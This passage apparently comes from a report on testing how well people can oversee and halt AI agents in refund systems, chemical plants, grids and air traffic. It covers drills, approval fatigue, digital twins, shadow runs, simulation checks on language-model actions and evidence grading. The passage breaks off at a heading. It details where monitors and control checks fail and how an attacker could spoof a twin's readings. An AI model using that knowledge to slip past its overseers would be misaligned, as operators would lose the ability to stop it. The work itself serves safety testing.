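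Participants also risk nothing, which makes a test agent easier to halt but can slow people down. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers who feel safe in a simulator may feel less urgency and so take over more slowly than they would on a road. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, so there is little road data to check this against. The realism of the simulator did not significantly affect takeover times in their statistical model, but another review, of 36 papers, found shorter times in simpler experiments that used basic simulators. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount of time will not correct a drill result for these effects.

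### Making drills less predictable

The obvious remedies are to give no warning, use ordinary shifts, add competing alarms and vary the scenario. Variety has some experimental support. In one study, pilots who trained in a simulator on varied, unpredictable scenarios coped better with a later surprise than pilots whose training was more predictable. The groups did not differ significantly in control tests, which suggests that the training helped specifically with surprises. Casner draws a similar conclusion from the 747 experiment and recommends practising an emergency in more than one form, sometimes without warning.

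The refund fault is easy to vary. It might appear as a sudden surge one month and a slow trickle the next. In a third version, the number of refunds is normal but the money goes to the wrong customers, so an alarm that counts refunds doesn't go off. In a fourth, a genuine rush of returns hides the fault. The right response to all four is a pause, but the operator has to recognise each one by different signs.

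The case for the other three remedies depends more on the advantages they remove from a drill. Surprise keeps people from expecting the event. Ordinary shifts include tired people, small crews and awkward handovers. Competing alarms make it harder to pick out the important one, as they did on the 737 MAX flights. These are good reasons to believe that a less predictable drill gives a more accurate measurement, but they aren't evidence of how much it improves people's performance in a later incident.

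An organisation could run both announced and unannounced drills and compare the results. If staff notice the fault after two minutes when they expect it and after six when they don't, the extra four minutes would cost £1,920 at the refund agent's rate of loss. The unannounced drill is closer to what staff would do on an ordinary night. A large gap suggests that the retailer needs a better alarm more than it needs more training, because the announced drill shows that staff can respond faster when they expect a fault.

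### Approval by habit

Many organisations rely on a person to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this arrangement reduces the attention it depends on. Agents ask for permission so often that people stop looking closely at what they are approving, a problem known as approval fatigue. Agents also produce plans, reasoning and tool requests faster than anyone can read them. People tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, especially when they have too much to do.

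Expertise only partly protects against poor supervision. In research that Mitchell and colleagues review, experienced software developers took shortcuts when supervising coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Experts also tended to rely too much on AI for work slightly outside their speciality, such as coding in an unfamiliar language.

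An organisation can test for habitual approval by planting requests that a careful reviewer would refuse. Ordinary accuracy figures won't reveal the problem, because a reviewer who sees 400 refund requests a day, two of them wrong, can approve everything and still be 99.5% accurate. If the organisation plants 20 wrong requests over several weeks and the reviewer catches 12, it knows that the check misses many errors. It can also compare catch rates at the start and end of a shift.

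The planted requests must go to a dummy payment service, so that a careless approval doesn't send real money. They also have to be rare, since a reviewer who finds an error every hour will be more alert than usual. The organisers should also count how many genuine requests the reviewer refuses, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch all 20 planted ones.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction at important moments and to build displays that help people catch up when they lose track of what the agent is doing. They want employers to rotate reviewers and teach them to recognise fatigue. These ideas come largely from research on other kinds of automation, so an organisation that adopts them should check whether its reviewers catch more planted errors afterwards.

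Another option is to ask for fewer approvals, but reviewers can then miss some faults. The retailer might require approval only for refunds above £200, which could reduce 400 requests a day to 20. The faulty agent in the earlier drill issued refunds averaging £40, so most or all of them would not have reached the reviewer. With this rule, the retailer would also need a separate alarm for unusual numbers of small refunds.

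### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents have the same effect. They cite research linking prolonged AI use with weaker critical thinking, lower vigilance and a reduced ability to recognise something abnormal. They also worry that people who learn a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skills needed to take over.

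The evidence is uneven. Some of it comes from developers' accounts of their own experience, which can't show how many errors they miss. One study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing essays is very different from noticing that a refund agent has gone wrong. Skills probably fade when people stop using them, but how fast they fade, and how much practice would prevent it, may differ a great deal between jobs.

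An organisation can measure this for its own staff. Before it introduces an agent, it can ask a group of employees to handle 50 old complaints by hand, and record how long they take and how many they get wrong. It can repeat the exercise every few months with different complaints of similar difficulty. New employees should take part too, with their results kept separate, since an overall average could hide a lack of skill among them. If there is no baseline from before the agent was introduced, the first exercise can at least serve as the baseline for later ones.

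The test should require people to make the decisions that the agent normally makes. An employee may remember how to issue a refund on the payment provider's website but no longer know when a damaged parcel qualifies for one. The test won't reveal that gap if the organisers supply the correct decision and only time how long the employee takes to enter it.

### Seventy-two hours without AI

One proposal would require petrochemical plants to pass a test of manual fallback. Each plant would have to show that it can operate for 72 hours without its AI, within agreed limits on errors. The proposal would also set a deadline for reaching safe manual control. For example, operators might have 30 minutes after switching off the AI to get a unit demonstrably stable.

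The first 30 minutes test whether the people on duty can take over. Three days cover nine eight-hour shifts, so they test whether several crews can run the plant, hand over to each other and cope with problems that build up slowly. Neither period is based on measurements. Each plant should set its own periods according to how long a unit can safely remain unsettled and how long engineers might need to investigate a faulty AI.

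Chemical plants already have safety systems that can bring a unit to a safe state within seconds or tens of seconds without AI. These would stay on throughout the test. They protect the plant from an immediate accident, but being able to shut down doesn't mean staff can run the plant manually. Manual operation matters more in a hospital, which has to keep treating patients even if engineers need three days to repair the software.

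In most documented plants, the AI only advises operators or optimises settings on top of the ordinary control system. Exceptions include a 35-day field test in which Yokogawa and JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant. Without AI, operators still have their control screens, wired alarms and written procedures, but they lose the suggested settings, alarm filtering and forecasts of equipment failure. Staff who have used these tools every day may find the remaining screens hard to read.

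The proposal specifies when to switch the AI off and who may do it. The triggers include corrupted sensor data, unstable control actions, readings that approach an emergency shutdown limit, and an operator's sense that the AI's advice conflicts with what is happening in the plant. Console operators could switch it off for any of these reasons without waiting for the AI team. Shift supervisors would decide how long it stays off. Cyber-security staff would investigate but could not veto an urgent safety decision. The AI would return first as an adviser, while people continued to run the unit and compared their decisions with its advice.

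One tabletop case involves a distillation column that has used AI for three years. The AI begins to recommend more aggressive settings, the column becomes unstable, and security staff suspect tampering. The operators switch the AI off and expect to stabilise the column within 15 to 30 minutes. It takes them considerably longer, because they have to work out safe settings from the written procedures and coordinate with neighbouring units. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has only seen this covered in training slides.

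This case is hypothetical. No plant supplied the data, and the long delay is an assumption. The case is useful as a list of things to check, such as how many operators have ever run the column by hand, but it is not evidence that real plants would miss a 30-minute deadline.

### What it would cost

Running a plant for three days without its AI could be expensive. Output may fall, extra staff may have to work nights, and operators would handle hazardous materials in a way they have seldom practised. The proposal doesn't compare the costs and benefits, which would probably differ between sectors.

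As a rough example, suppose the plant loses £20,000 a day without AI, so the full exercise costs £60,000, and there is a 10% chance of a long AI failure before the next exercise. The exercise pays for itself if it would reduce the loss from such a failure by more than £600,000. A single shift on a training simulator might cost £6,000, so under the same assumptions it would have to reduce the loss by only £60,000.

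The first few hours of practice are also likely to reveal the most basic problems, such as missing passwords, outdated procedures and operators who have never worked without the AI. There is little point in paying for three days of practice until the plant has fixed those. It could start with a tabletop exercise and a simulator, then run one unit by hand for a shift when maintenance has already taken the AI offline. Longer practice is still useful, because tired crews, handovers and growing backlogs don't appear in a short exercise. But the plant can decide whether to pay for it after seeing how its staff managed the first shift.

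## Digital twins in the testing of AI-run infrastructure

A plant that can't run a unit without AI for a shift can let its operators practise on a digital twin. Grid, rail and air traffic operators have even fewer chances to practise on live systems, because it would be too dangerous to overload a power line or steer two aircraft towards each other to test how people respond. Engineers also use twins to test the AI itself, and much of the published work covers only that use.

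*Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024), a US National Academies study, defines a digital twin as needing to stay up to date with data from its asset and make predictions that inform decisions. An ordinary simulator needs no connection to a particular plant and might represent a typical distillation column that starts clean and half full. A twin starts from the current state of one column, including details such as a dirty heat exchanger or a sticking valve. These details can affect how much time an operator has to intervene.

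### How a twin works

A digital twin is built around a model that calculates what the asset will do next. A physical model uses equations, such as the rule that the change in a tank's volume of liquid equals inflow minus outflow. A learned model uses patterns found in past records. It can capture behaviour that is hard to write as equations, but it is unreliable in conditions that the records don't contain, which include most emergencies.

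Many twins combine physical models with statistics. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a twin of the airspace that controllers manage from the London Area Control Centre. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and the air traffic company NATS began with a standard physical model of aircraft performance and replaced its fixed figures for airspeed, thrust and drag with values drawn from statistics on past flights. The physics rules out impossible climbs, and the statistics reproduce how airlines actually fly. Because pilots, winds and aircraft weights vary, the twin generates a range of plausible flight paths.

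Live data then keep the model in step with the asset. The airspace twin receives each aircraft's position about every six seconds, along with flight plans and controllers' instructions. Sensors are imprecise, however, and some quantities have no sensor at all, so a twin also needs state estimation, which combines the model's prediction with the measurements. A simple version is:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

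K is a number between 0 and 1. If the model predicts 40 m³ in a tank, the sensor reads 41 m³ and K is 0.3, the new estimate is 40.3 m³. With a low K, the twin mostly follows its model and responds slowly to real changes, while a high K makes it follow the sensor, including any faults. Standard methods such as the Kalman filter calculate K from the uncertainty of the model and the measurement.

The National Academies treat two-way interaction between the twin and the asset as central. A person can read the twin's forecast and adjust a valve, or the response can be automatic. The survey *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025) distinguishes two automatic arrangements, one in which a learned controller stays on the digital side and sends commands to the asset, and one in which engineers install some or all of the controller on the asset. In an emergency, cutting the link would stop commands from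 a controller on the digital side, but an installed controller could keep running. Operators should know which arrangement they have before they rely on cutting the link.

### Calibration, validation and drift

Some values in a digital twin, such as the capacity of a worn pump, are uncertain at first. Engineers calibrate the twin by adjusting these values until it reproduces the plant's past behaviour. They then validate it against records they did not use for calibration, because a twin with enough adjustable values can match the calibration records closely and still predict badly.

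The researchers validated the airspace twin against a week of traffic from July 2019. They started the twin from the aircraft's real positions, gave it the controllers' real instructions and compared its predictions with what the aircraft did. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet a minute, compared with 1,009 for the standard model. The error in airspeed fell from 23 knots to 17. This is a large improvement, but an aircraft descending 566 feet a minute faster than predicted would be more than 1,100 feet below its predicted height after two minutes. A week from 2019 also can't show whether the model has kept up with later changes in how airlines fly.

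The researchers validated the twin separately for training exercises. They replayed 31 exercises from NATS' assessment course for trainee controllers, using records of 32 runs of each, and issued the trainees' instructions at the original times. Instructors had suggested that errors below 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well below those limits, but they cover every aircraft and run, so a few aircraft could still have been far from their correct positions.

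A simulator can be free of programming errors and still not match the plant it is meant to represent. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) built a simulated chemical plant that makes acetone, with a reactor, a distillation column, alarms and eleven automatic safety functions. The software has 178 automated tests, including checks that material doesn't appear or vanish. Vyas and Mercangöz note that these checks are evidence that the calculations are consistent, but don't establish that the simulator matches an industrial plant. No matching plant exists, because they changed the chemistry to create a convenient test problem.

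Even a well-validated twin becomes less accurate if the asset changes and the twin does not. This twin drift can be hard to see because state estimation partly hides it. Suppose a tank receives 3.0 m³ of water a minute, and the twin assumes that a pump removes 2.2 m³ a minute, leaving a net inflow of 0.8 m³. The pump has worn and now removes only 1.8 m³ a minute, so the true net inflow is 1.2 m³.

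Each minute, the real tank gains 0.4 m³ more than the twin predicts. If the twin corrects half of the gap at each reading, its displayed volume settles 0.4 m³ below the true one. On a large tank, that difference could be mistaken for sensor error. The display looks right, but the twin's forecasts still use a fill rate of 0.8 m³ a minute.

Corrections that always go in the same direction suggest that the twin needs recalibrating. Engineers can set an alarm on the average correction over an hour, and recalibrate after maintenance. They shouldn't let the twin recalibrate itself without a check, because a real fault can produce the same pattern. A blocked outlet would also make the tank fill faster than predicted, and a twin that adjusted to it would treat the blockage as normal.

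Updates to a digital twin can also change the results of a drill. Vyas and Mercangöz ran their experiments on version 1.0 of their simulator and warn that scores may differ in version 1.1, which changes the range of a steam valve and some control limits. An organisation should therefore record which version of the twin its staff used and repeat important drills after a major update.

### Rehearsing faults and overrides offline

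For an offline rehearsal, engineers copy the twin's current or past state, disconnect the copy from the asset and introduce a fault. Operators respond from a realistic console. The rehearsal produces a record of what they did, how the simulated asset responded and whether it reached a safety limit.

Engineers can first run the fault with nobody intervening to find out how much time operators have. Vyas and Mercangöz did this for their simulated plant before testing any AI. The results for some single faults show how widely the times vary.

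| Fault | Time from fault to automatic shutdown |
|---|---|
| The pump that returns liquid to the top of the column stops | 7 minutes |
| The product pump stops | 12 minutes |
| The condenser loses most of its cooling | 13 minutes |
| The drum that collects the condensed liquid leaks | 36 minutes |
| The feed pump stops | 71 minutes |
| The hydrogen vent loses most of its capacity | 2 hours 48 minutes |
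| A pressure sensor reads too low | 3 hours 8 minutes |

These times apply only to this invented plant, but a real plant could use the same method to decide which drills to run. For the first fault, staff must find and start the standby pump within seven minutes, so a drill should time each step. The faulty sensor leaves enough time for a shift handover, so a drill might test whether the outgoing crew mentions the odd readings.

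A rehearsal should also include overrides that fail. Vyas and Mercangöz's simulator distinguishes between the operator's request, the command the safety system allows and the movement the equipment delivers. For example, if the hydrogen vent is faulty, the safety system can order it fully open while the valve opens only 20%. A twin without this distinction would treat every override as successful once it was ordered.

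A small modelling error can change the result of a drill, as the tank with the worn pump shows. Suppose the tank has 12 m³ of free space when an alarm sounds, and an operator needs 11 minutes to reach a manual valve and close the inlet.

| | In the twin | At the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Net inflow | 0.8 m³ a minute | 1.2 m³ a minute |
| Time to overflow | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Water added in 11 minutes | 8.8 m³ | 13.2 m³ |
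| Result | Passes with 4 minutes to spare | Overflows by 1.2 m³ |

The operator does the same thing in the same time in both cases. The twin's figure for the pump is wrong by only 0.4 m³ out of 2.2 m³, or about 18%, but the net inflow is the small difference between two large flows. The true net inflow is therefore 50% higher than predicted, and the operator has a third less time.

Engineers can work out how much prediction error the four spare minutes cover by dividing the 12 m³ of free space by the operator's 11-minute response time. The operator is fast enough as long as the net inflow stays below about 1.09 m³ a minute, which is 36% above the prediction. If past predictions have been wrong by as much as 50%, engineers should run the drill at 1.2 m³ a minute, which the operator would fail. They could then move the valve control closer to the operator or set the alarm to sound earlier.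 At 1.2 m³ a minute, an alarm that sounds with 15 m³ of free space remaining would leave 12.5 minutes.

Rehearsals become less reliable as the simulated damage gets worse, because engineers have few records of wrecked equipment to validate the model against. Brucherseifer, Winter and colleagues, in *Digital Twin conceptual framework for improving critical infrastructure resilience* (2021), note that a disruption may severely damage infrastructure and leave the situation unclear, so crisis tools have to adapt to the infrastructure's changed structure. A twin is most useful during such a disruption, which may also destroy the sensors it depends on. Some drills should therefore remove part of the data to test whether operators notice that the twin's picture is incomplete.

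### Running the AI in shadow

In a shadow run, the AI receives live data and proposes actions, but operators run the asset as usual and none of the AI's proposals take effect. Engineers compare the proposals with what the operators did. Where they differ, engineers can run the twin from the same moment to estimate what the AI's action would have done. A shadow run is a good way to find out whether an AI that worked in simulation can cope with missing data, late readings and ordinary traffic.

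An AI can score well on agreement with operators because most decisions are routine. If it agrees with them on 99% of 2,000 decisions, the 20 disagreements could include every decision about a fault. Engineers need to report the results for fault decisions separately. They also need someone to judge whether the AI or the operator was right, since operators make mistakes too.

The AI also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. If it proposes a setting that would slowly empty a tank, the operator chooses a better one, and the AI's next proposal starts from a tank that is still adequately full. The twin can simulate the effects of the AI's choices over a longer period, but the longer the simulation runs, the more the comparison depends on the twin's accuracy.

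The airspace twin has a similar limitation. Users choose which sectors to simulate, and the twin replays recorded traffic everywhere else. An aircraft outside the simulated sectors follows its recorded path whatever the AI does, so the test can't show how the AI's decisions would affect that aircraft. The live feed could support shadow running, but the AI trials that Pepper and colleagues describe followed the format of trainee controllers' simulator exams.

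The log should also record the time of each proposal and each action, because a proposal that matches the operator's action but arrives four minutes later would have been useless. Engineers should decide whether operators can see the AI's proposals. Operators who see them may copy them, which inflates the agreement, but those who don't will get no practice in supervising the AI.

A shadow run doesn't test intervention, because there is nothing to stop. Engineers could add a partial test by asking a supervisor to mark each proposal they would have blocked, and recording how long that takes. This would show whether the supervisor notices bad proposals, but not whether a stop command works or what happens after it.

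### Checking each action before it reaches the asset

A twin can also check an AI's actions while the AI is running the asset. The AI proposes an action, the twin projects its effects, and the software either passes the action to the asset or returns it for revision. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025) describes a similar loop for industrial control, in which validators return faulty plans and control actions to the AI for correction.

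A fair comparison of recovery plans requires each one to start from the same state. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) describes an AI that plans the recovery of a computer network after an attack. It tries each plan in a digital twin, an emulated network, then restores the twin to a saved checkpoint before trying the next. It rules out plans that fail validation and scores the rest by how long they took. The selected plan also runs in the twin, so the results don't show how well the method works on a live network, which would keep changing while the AI tried out its plans.

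Vyas and Mercangöz measured whether such checks prevented shutdowns in their simulated plant. They gave four small language models 20 scenarios with one, two or three faults. Without intervention, the plant shut down in 18 of the 20 scenarios. The models could start standby pumps, change the production rate, adjust control targets and request a few other operations, but they couldn't override the safety functions.

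In the twin check, the software simulated the next 30 minutes under each proposal. It accepted a proposal if it would restore normal operation without breaching a safety limit or raising a new serious alarm. If none of up to four proposals passed, the software used the best one, if it was better than doing nothing. A separate rule check, which involved no simulation, required the AI to cite evidence from a trusted record and to stay within its authority and the operating procedures. The table shows the number of shutdowns in 20 scenarios.

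| AI model and set-up | No check | Twin check | Rule check | Average time per decision with the twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 5 | 5 | 167 seconds |
| GPT-5 nano, deciding after new events | 7 | 7 | 5 | 118 seconds |
| Qwen3 8B, deciding after new events | 7 | 7 | 8 | 336 seconds |
| Mistral 7B, deciding after new events | 7 | 7 | 7 | 405 seconds |
| Llama 3.2 3B, deciding after new events | 13 | 12 | 7 | 109 seconds |

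The twin check made a clear difference in only one of the five set-ups. The researchers ran each combination once, so differences of one or two shutdowns may be due to chance. The rule check also changed how the AI planned and recorded its actions, so the improvement with Llama may come partly from that.

During one leak, without a check by the digital twin, the AI lowered the target level of a drum that was already leaking. The plant shut down about 13 minutes after the leak began, whereas it would have lasted 36 minutes with no AI. With the twin check, the software chose to lower production and raise the temperature target, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

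However, the twin could only choose among plans that the AI offered, so a better forecast would not help much if the AI never proposed the right action. In the four scenarios where a single pump stopped, Llama without a check did nothing, although starting the standby pump was the obvious remedy. The twin also projected only 30 minutes ahead, while the slowest faults took around three hours to shut the plant down.

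The conditions favoured the twin, because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant and had access to the plant's true state. A twin of a real plant would drift from it to some extent and would have to estimate its state from sensors. Vyas and Mercangöz list both problems as future work.

### Delay and shared errors

The researchers also paused the simulated plant's clock during every decision, so the times in the table had no effect on the outcome. At a real plant, the fault would continue while the AI decided. When the pump that returns liquid to the column stopped, the plant had about seven minutes before shutting down. In a separate test, the monitoring software took two minutes to confirm the same fault, which would leave about five minutes for a decision. On the researchers' equipment, Qwen3 took an average of 5.6 minutes per decision with the twin and Mistral took almost seven, so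 the plant would often have shut down before the AI acted.

Faster computers would help, but the projections can take most of the time. When GPT-5 nano made decisions after new events, the projections took 117 of the 147 minutes that the AI and its checks used across all the scenarios.

Grid operators can account for such delays with the "Last Time To Decide", which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (2025) as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and a power station needs 12 to change its output, the operator has eight minutes to decide. If the twin takes three minutes to check the action, the operator or AI has to propose it within five. In the tank example, the operator has four minutes to decide in the twin, but at the plant the time to decide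 ran out a minute before the alarm.

A check is also weak if the AI and the twin share a mistake. Suppose engineers trained an AI in the twin of the tank, where the net inflow is 0.8 m³ a minute. The AI proposes closing the inlet after 12 minutes. The plan passes the check in the twin, which predicts that 2.4 m³ of space will remain, but the real tank overflows after ten minutes. Passing the check adds no information about the inflow because the AI learned its figure from the twin.

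Engineers can reduce this risk by keeping some information independent. In the airspace twin, the AI receives a wind forecast, but a separate "true" wind, hidden from the AI, moves the aircraft, so the AI has to cope with forecast errors. In Vyas and Mercangöz's plant, the safety functions use the true state of the process, so a faulty control sensor can't affect them. A real tank could have a separate float switch that closes the inlet at a set height, whatever the twin predicts.

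### Process plants

Vyas and Mercangöz's experiments tested only the AI. A script simulated the shift operator, requesting a reset of the safety functions every five minutes once the last fault had ended. Vyas and Mercangöz say that others could test human operators in the same scenarios, provided that the operators and the AI have comparable information and time.

Four of the scenarios, all involving a loss of condenser cooling, would be especially useful for that. A separate analysis found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits in these scenarios. The best available response was to escalate. A drill could test whether the AI recognises this early enough, and whether the operator who receives the call can shut the plant down in an orderly way before the safety functions do it abruptly.

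The 35-day Yokogawa and JSR trial is stronger evidence about an AI's performance because it involved real equipment, but steady operation doesn't test human intervention. If the AI runs well throughout, operators may have no reason to take over, and the trial can't show how quickly they would unless someone stages a fault.

### Power grids and railways

Grid engineers already use simulation to check their own decisions. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues explain that when a line is close to its limit, engineers look for remedies by hand, such as changing how lines connect or moving production to another power station. They then verify these remedies in a simulation, and usually also check that the grid could survive losing any one component. An AI assistant could suggest more options than an engineer has time to find.

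*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool used in the control room of a transmission system operator, which runs a high-voltage grid. The tool presents several options with evidence for and against each, instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. The aim is to keep human operators from trusting the AI too much or too little. Because they remain in charge of the action, the deployment shows that the tool is practical but doesn't test whether anyone could stop an AI that acts by itself.

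Much of the research takes place in simulators. *AI for the operation of critical infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) lists three open environments used by AI4REALNET, a European project that includes grid and rail operators: Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic. Researchers can use them to compare AI agents under the same conditions, and Grid2Op has been the basis of public competitions. They are not digital twins because they lack live data from a particular network. A high score shows that an agent can run the simulated network, but it gives little information about the people who would supervise the agent.

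Some grid research considers the handover to a person. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a proposed AI agent that warns operators in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. A drill could measure how often the warning comes early enough for the operator to decide how to fix the problem.

A delay to one train can spread across a railway network, and staff may have only minutes to respond to an accident or a technical failure. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe two ways of using AI to reschedule trains. In the first, people and the AI propose and check solutions together. In the second, the AI detects problems and changes the schedule by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust its priorities. The second has a greater need for intervention drills, because a supervisor who disagrees with the AI may have to take over a timetable it has already changed. The descriptions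 are use cases developed with railway companies and contain no measurements of such a takeover.

### Air traffic control

In the strongest test of AI in the airspace twin, researchers assessed agents in January and August 2025 in much the same way as NATS assesses trainee controllers in their first simulator exams. Each agent did three 30-minute runs, and a separate assessor moderated the results. In January, an agent based on written rules was unsatisfactory in all four areas of competence. By August, it was satisfactory in three, which Pepper and colleagues describe as close to a pass.

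These measured results come from qualified assessors who judged the AI against a standard that already applies to humans. The assessors could catch poor judgement that an automatic count of near-misses would overlook. The exams covered only basic competence in an artificial sector, and passing them would leave an AI a long way from permission to direct real flights.

The twin has most of what a test of human intervention would need. Controllers can watch the AI's planned manoeuvres on a display like the one they use at work, and take over individual aircraft. The software can also simulate a pilot who responds late or misunderstands an instruction. But the trials assessed how well the AI controlled the traffic, not how well a controller could step in when it failed. A future trial could introduce an error into the AI's plan and measure how long a controller takes to notice it, take over and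 restore safe distances between aircraft.

Radio failures and aircraft that stray into the wrong airspace are also left for future work. They are good subjects for a takeover drill because the controller would have to deal with both an unusual event and an AI that may never have been trained on it.

Pepper and colleagues also note that no comprehensive framework yet exists for approving digital twins in air traffic management, and that it is unclear whether regulators should assess a twin and an AI agent separately or together. Assessing them together makes shared errors easier to find, but an update to either one could then require reassessing both.

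### Factories and data centres

In some factories, operators may intervene through the twin itself. *Cyber-Physical Digital Factory Architecture as the Enabler of Disembodied Work* (2026) describes machines that work by themselves until they no longer meet set confidence and safety criteria. Control then passes to a remote operator with an extended-reality headset or similar equipment. The researchers demonstrated parts of the design in machining, battery disassembly and robotic surface finishing.

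Human takeover is part of this design, but the paper presents the demonstrations as proof that different machines can work within one system. To test the takeover, engineers would have to measure how long a remote operator takes to understand the scene and bring the machine under control. They would also have to cut the connection during the takeover, because a distant operator can't walk over and press the emergency stop.

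The available digital twin designs for data centres are still proposals. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes a control loop in which an AI agent decides how to coordinate computing, networks and energy, and a twin simulates each action before the system carries it out. Such a check is plausibly needed because these systems depend on each other. Moving more work into a room raises its power use and heat, which may require more cooling and therefore more water. A related paper, *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (Cruzes, 2026), proposes treating limits on carbon and water as absolute, so that the software rejects any plan that breaks them. It compares scenarios on that basis and does not test operators.

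An operator's override could conflict with the digital twin in such a system. Suppose a cooling pump fails and an engineer wants to move work to another site immediately, but the twin rejects the move because it would exceed that site's water limit. Somebody has to decide beforehand whether the engineer can overrule the twin, and a drill should include a case where the twin is wrong.

### The data connection as a security risk

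A twin needs data from the asset and sometimes sends commands back. Singh and colleagues cite security research warning that these connections can give attackers more ways in, through the data, the model, the surrounding services and the links to the physical equipment.

An attacker could do harm without controlling the plant. If the tank's twin received a false level reading that was 2 m³ too low, it would show 14 m³ of free space instead of 12 and predict 17.5 minutes to overflow. Operators would think they had plenty of time, and an automatic check might approve a dangerous delay. A tamper-proof log of the readings would not prevent this, because it would preserve the false value. Operators need a second instrument that doesn't share the first one's connection.

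An attacker who steals a twin can rehearse on it as easily as the defenders can. A list of the faults that leave operators the least time to respond would help the attacker choose which pump to target. Organisations should protect the twin and the results of their drills as carefully as the plans of the plant.

For offline rehearsals, engineers can use a one-way link that lets data leave the plant but allows nothing back, so a practice command can't reach real equipment. A one-way link doesn't suit a twin that checks live actions, because the twin's approval has to reach the plant. In that case, a separate gateway could accept only a short list of commands within fixed limits, so that an attacker who controlled the twin could not send the plant anything else.

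The emergency stop should not depend on the twin at all. Brucherseifer and colleagues argue that a crisis-management tool becomes part of the infrastructure and must be as safe, secure and resilient as the infrastructure itself. That is a demanding standard for a system many organisations first build for planning or maintenance. If operators come to rely on the twin's display, losing it during an emergency could be as serious as losing a sensor.

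A red team can freeze the twin's data while the simulated plant continues to change, then measure how long operators take to notice that the steady readings are old. Showing the age of each reading would help them notice. The team should also disconnect the twin while the AI is proposing actions. Some systems may then let every action through unchecked, while others may block them all, including one that the plant urgently needs. Engineers should choose the safer default for each action and make sure that operators can still act by hand.

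## What a result in a replica shows about the live system

An organisation that rehearses a stop on a digital twin or a staging copy wants to learn about the live system. It usually reasons that an intervention that worked in the replica, under certain assumptions and in certain scenarios, will also work live. The drill shows only that the intervention worked under those conditions. That it will work live is a prediction, which can be wrong even if the drill was recorded perfectly.

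### Six assumptions

Singh and colleagues list six assumptions that connect such a record to a claim about live use. The refund drill shows how each could fail.

| Assumption | What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The replica reproduces everything that the claim depends on | The dummy payment provider cancels refunds instantly, while the real one takes five minutes |
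| Coverage | The scenarios include the faults and attackers that matter | Every drill leaves the login service running |
| Observability | The records capture what the claim is about | The log doesn't show whether the button stopped the last worker or a helpful engineer did |
| Containment | The limits on harm hold during the test | A test refund reaches the real provider |
| Transfer | There is good reason to expect the same result in live use | Nobody has compared the staging copy's behaviour with the live system's |
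| Governance | Suitable people review the record before anyone relies on it | The team that built the button also certifies it |

Writing the assumptions down helps the retailer learn from later surprises. If a live stop takes 15 minutes because the payment provider is slow, the retailer knows that its fidelity assumption was wrong and can look for other drill results that relied on it.

Repeating a drill doesn't test most of these assumptions. If the staging copy gives the same stopping time in 50 runs, the retailer has learned that the staging copy is consistent. A dummy provider that is always five minutes too fast would give equally consistent results.

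### No stronger than the weakest support

Singh and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim on fifteen dimensions, such as timing, network realism and containment. The grades are Strong, Moderate, Weak and Absent. A Strong grade requires documented measurements that other people can review, and unclear evidence counts as Absent. The claim as a whole can't have a higher grade than its weakest necessary support:

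L(D) = min e(d)

D is the claim about the live system, and d is each dimension the claim requires. Its grade is e(d), and L(D) is the highest grade the claim can have.

Suppose the retailer claims that an on-call operator can halt all live refunds within ten minutes. The dummy provider's ledger recorded every refund, so observability is Strong. Nobody has measured how long the real provider takes to act on a cancellation, so timing is Weak. Nobody has compared a stop in the staging copy with a live one, so the evidence of transfer is Absent. The claim therefore also gets an Absent grade.

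Another 500 drills in the same staging copy would not improve either of the low grades. Timing the real provider would improve one, but the claim would remain at Absent until somebody compared the replica with the live system. Meanwhile, the retailer could make the narrower claim that operators halted the refunds within ten minutes in the staging copy, with these particular faults, which requires good evidence only about the drill itself.

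Singh and colleagues apply the rule to several imagined test programmes. In one, a detector recognises attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments, and someone claims that the detector would protect a different water plant. The evidence is Strong for observability, containment and network realism. But it is Weak on whether attackers would approach the other plant in the same way and whether that plant has similar equipment and layout, so under the rule the claim is Weak.

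In another case, an AI agent completes most of its tasks on practice websites and with practice tools, and someone concludes that it can safely use real accounts. The test records may be complete and repeatable, but they include no evidence that permission limits would contain the agent on a real account. The claim's grade is therefore Absent, however many tasks the agent completed.

The rule is a policy for reviewers and doesn't estimate the probability of safety. A Strong grade doesn't mean that a stop works at any particular rate, such as 99% of the time. Singh and colleagues add that even all Strong grades would not prove a claim, because parts that work separately can fail in combination. The rule also gives the same result whether a claim has one Weak support or six.

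A claim's grade can depend on who decides which dimensions are necessary. Singh and colleagues say reviewers can't remove a dimension merely because its grade is inconvenient, but a retailer grading its own drill might be tempted to. This grading rule is probably most useful for deciding what to test next, since only better evidence on the weakest dimension can raise the claim's grade.

### What thirty clean drills show

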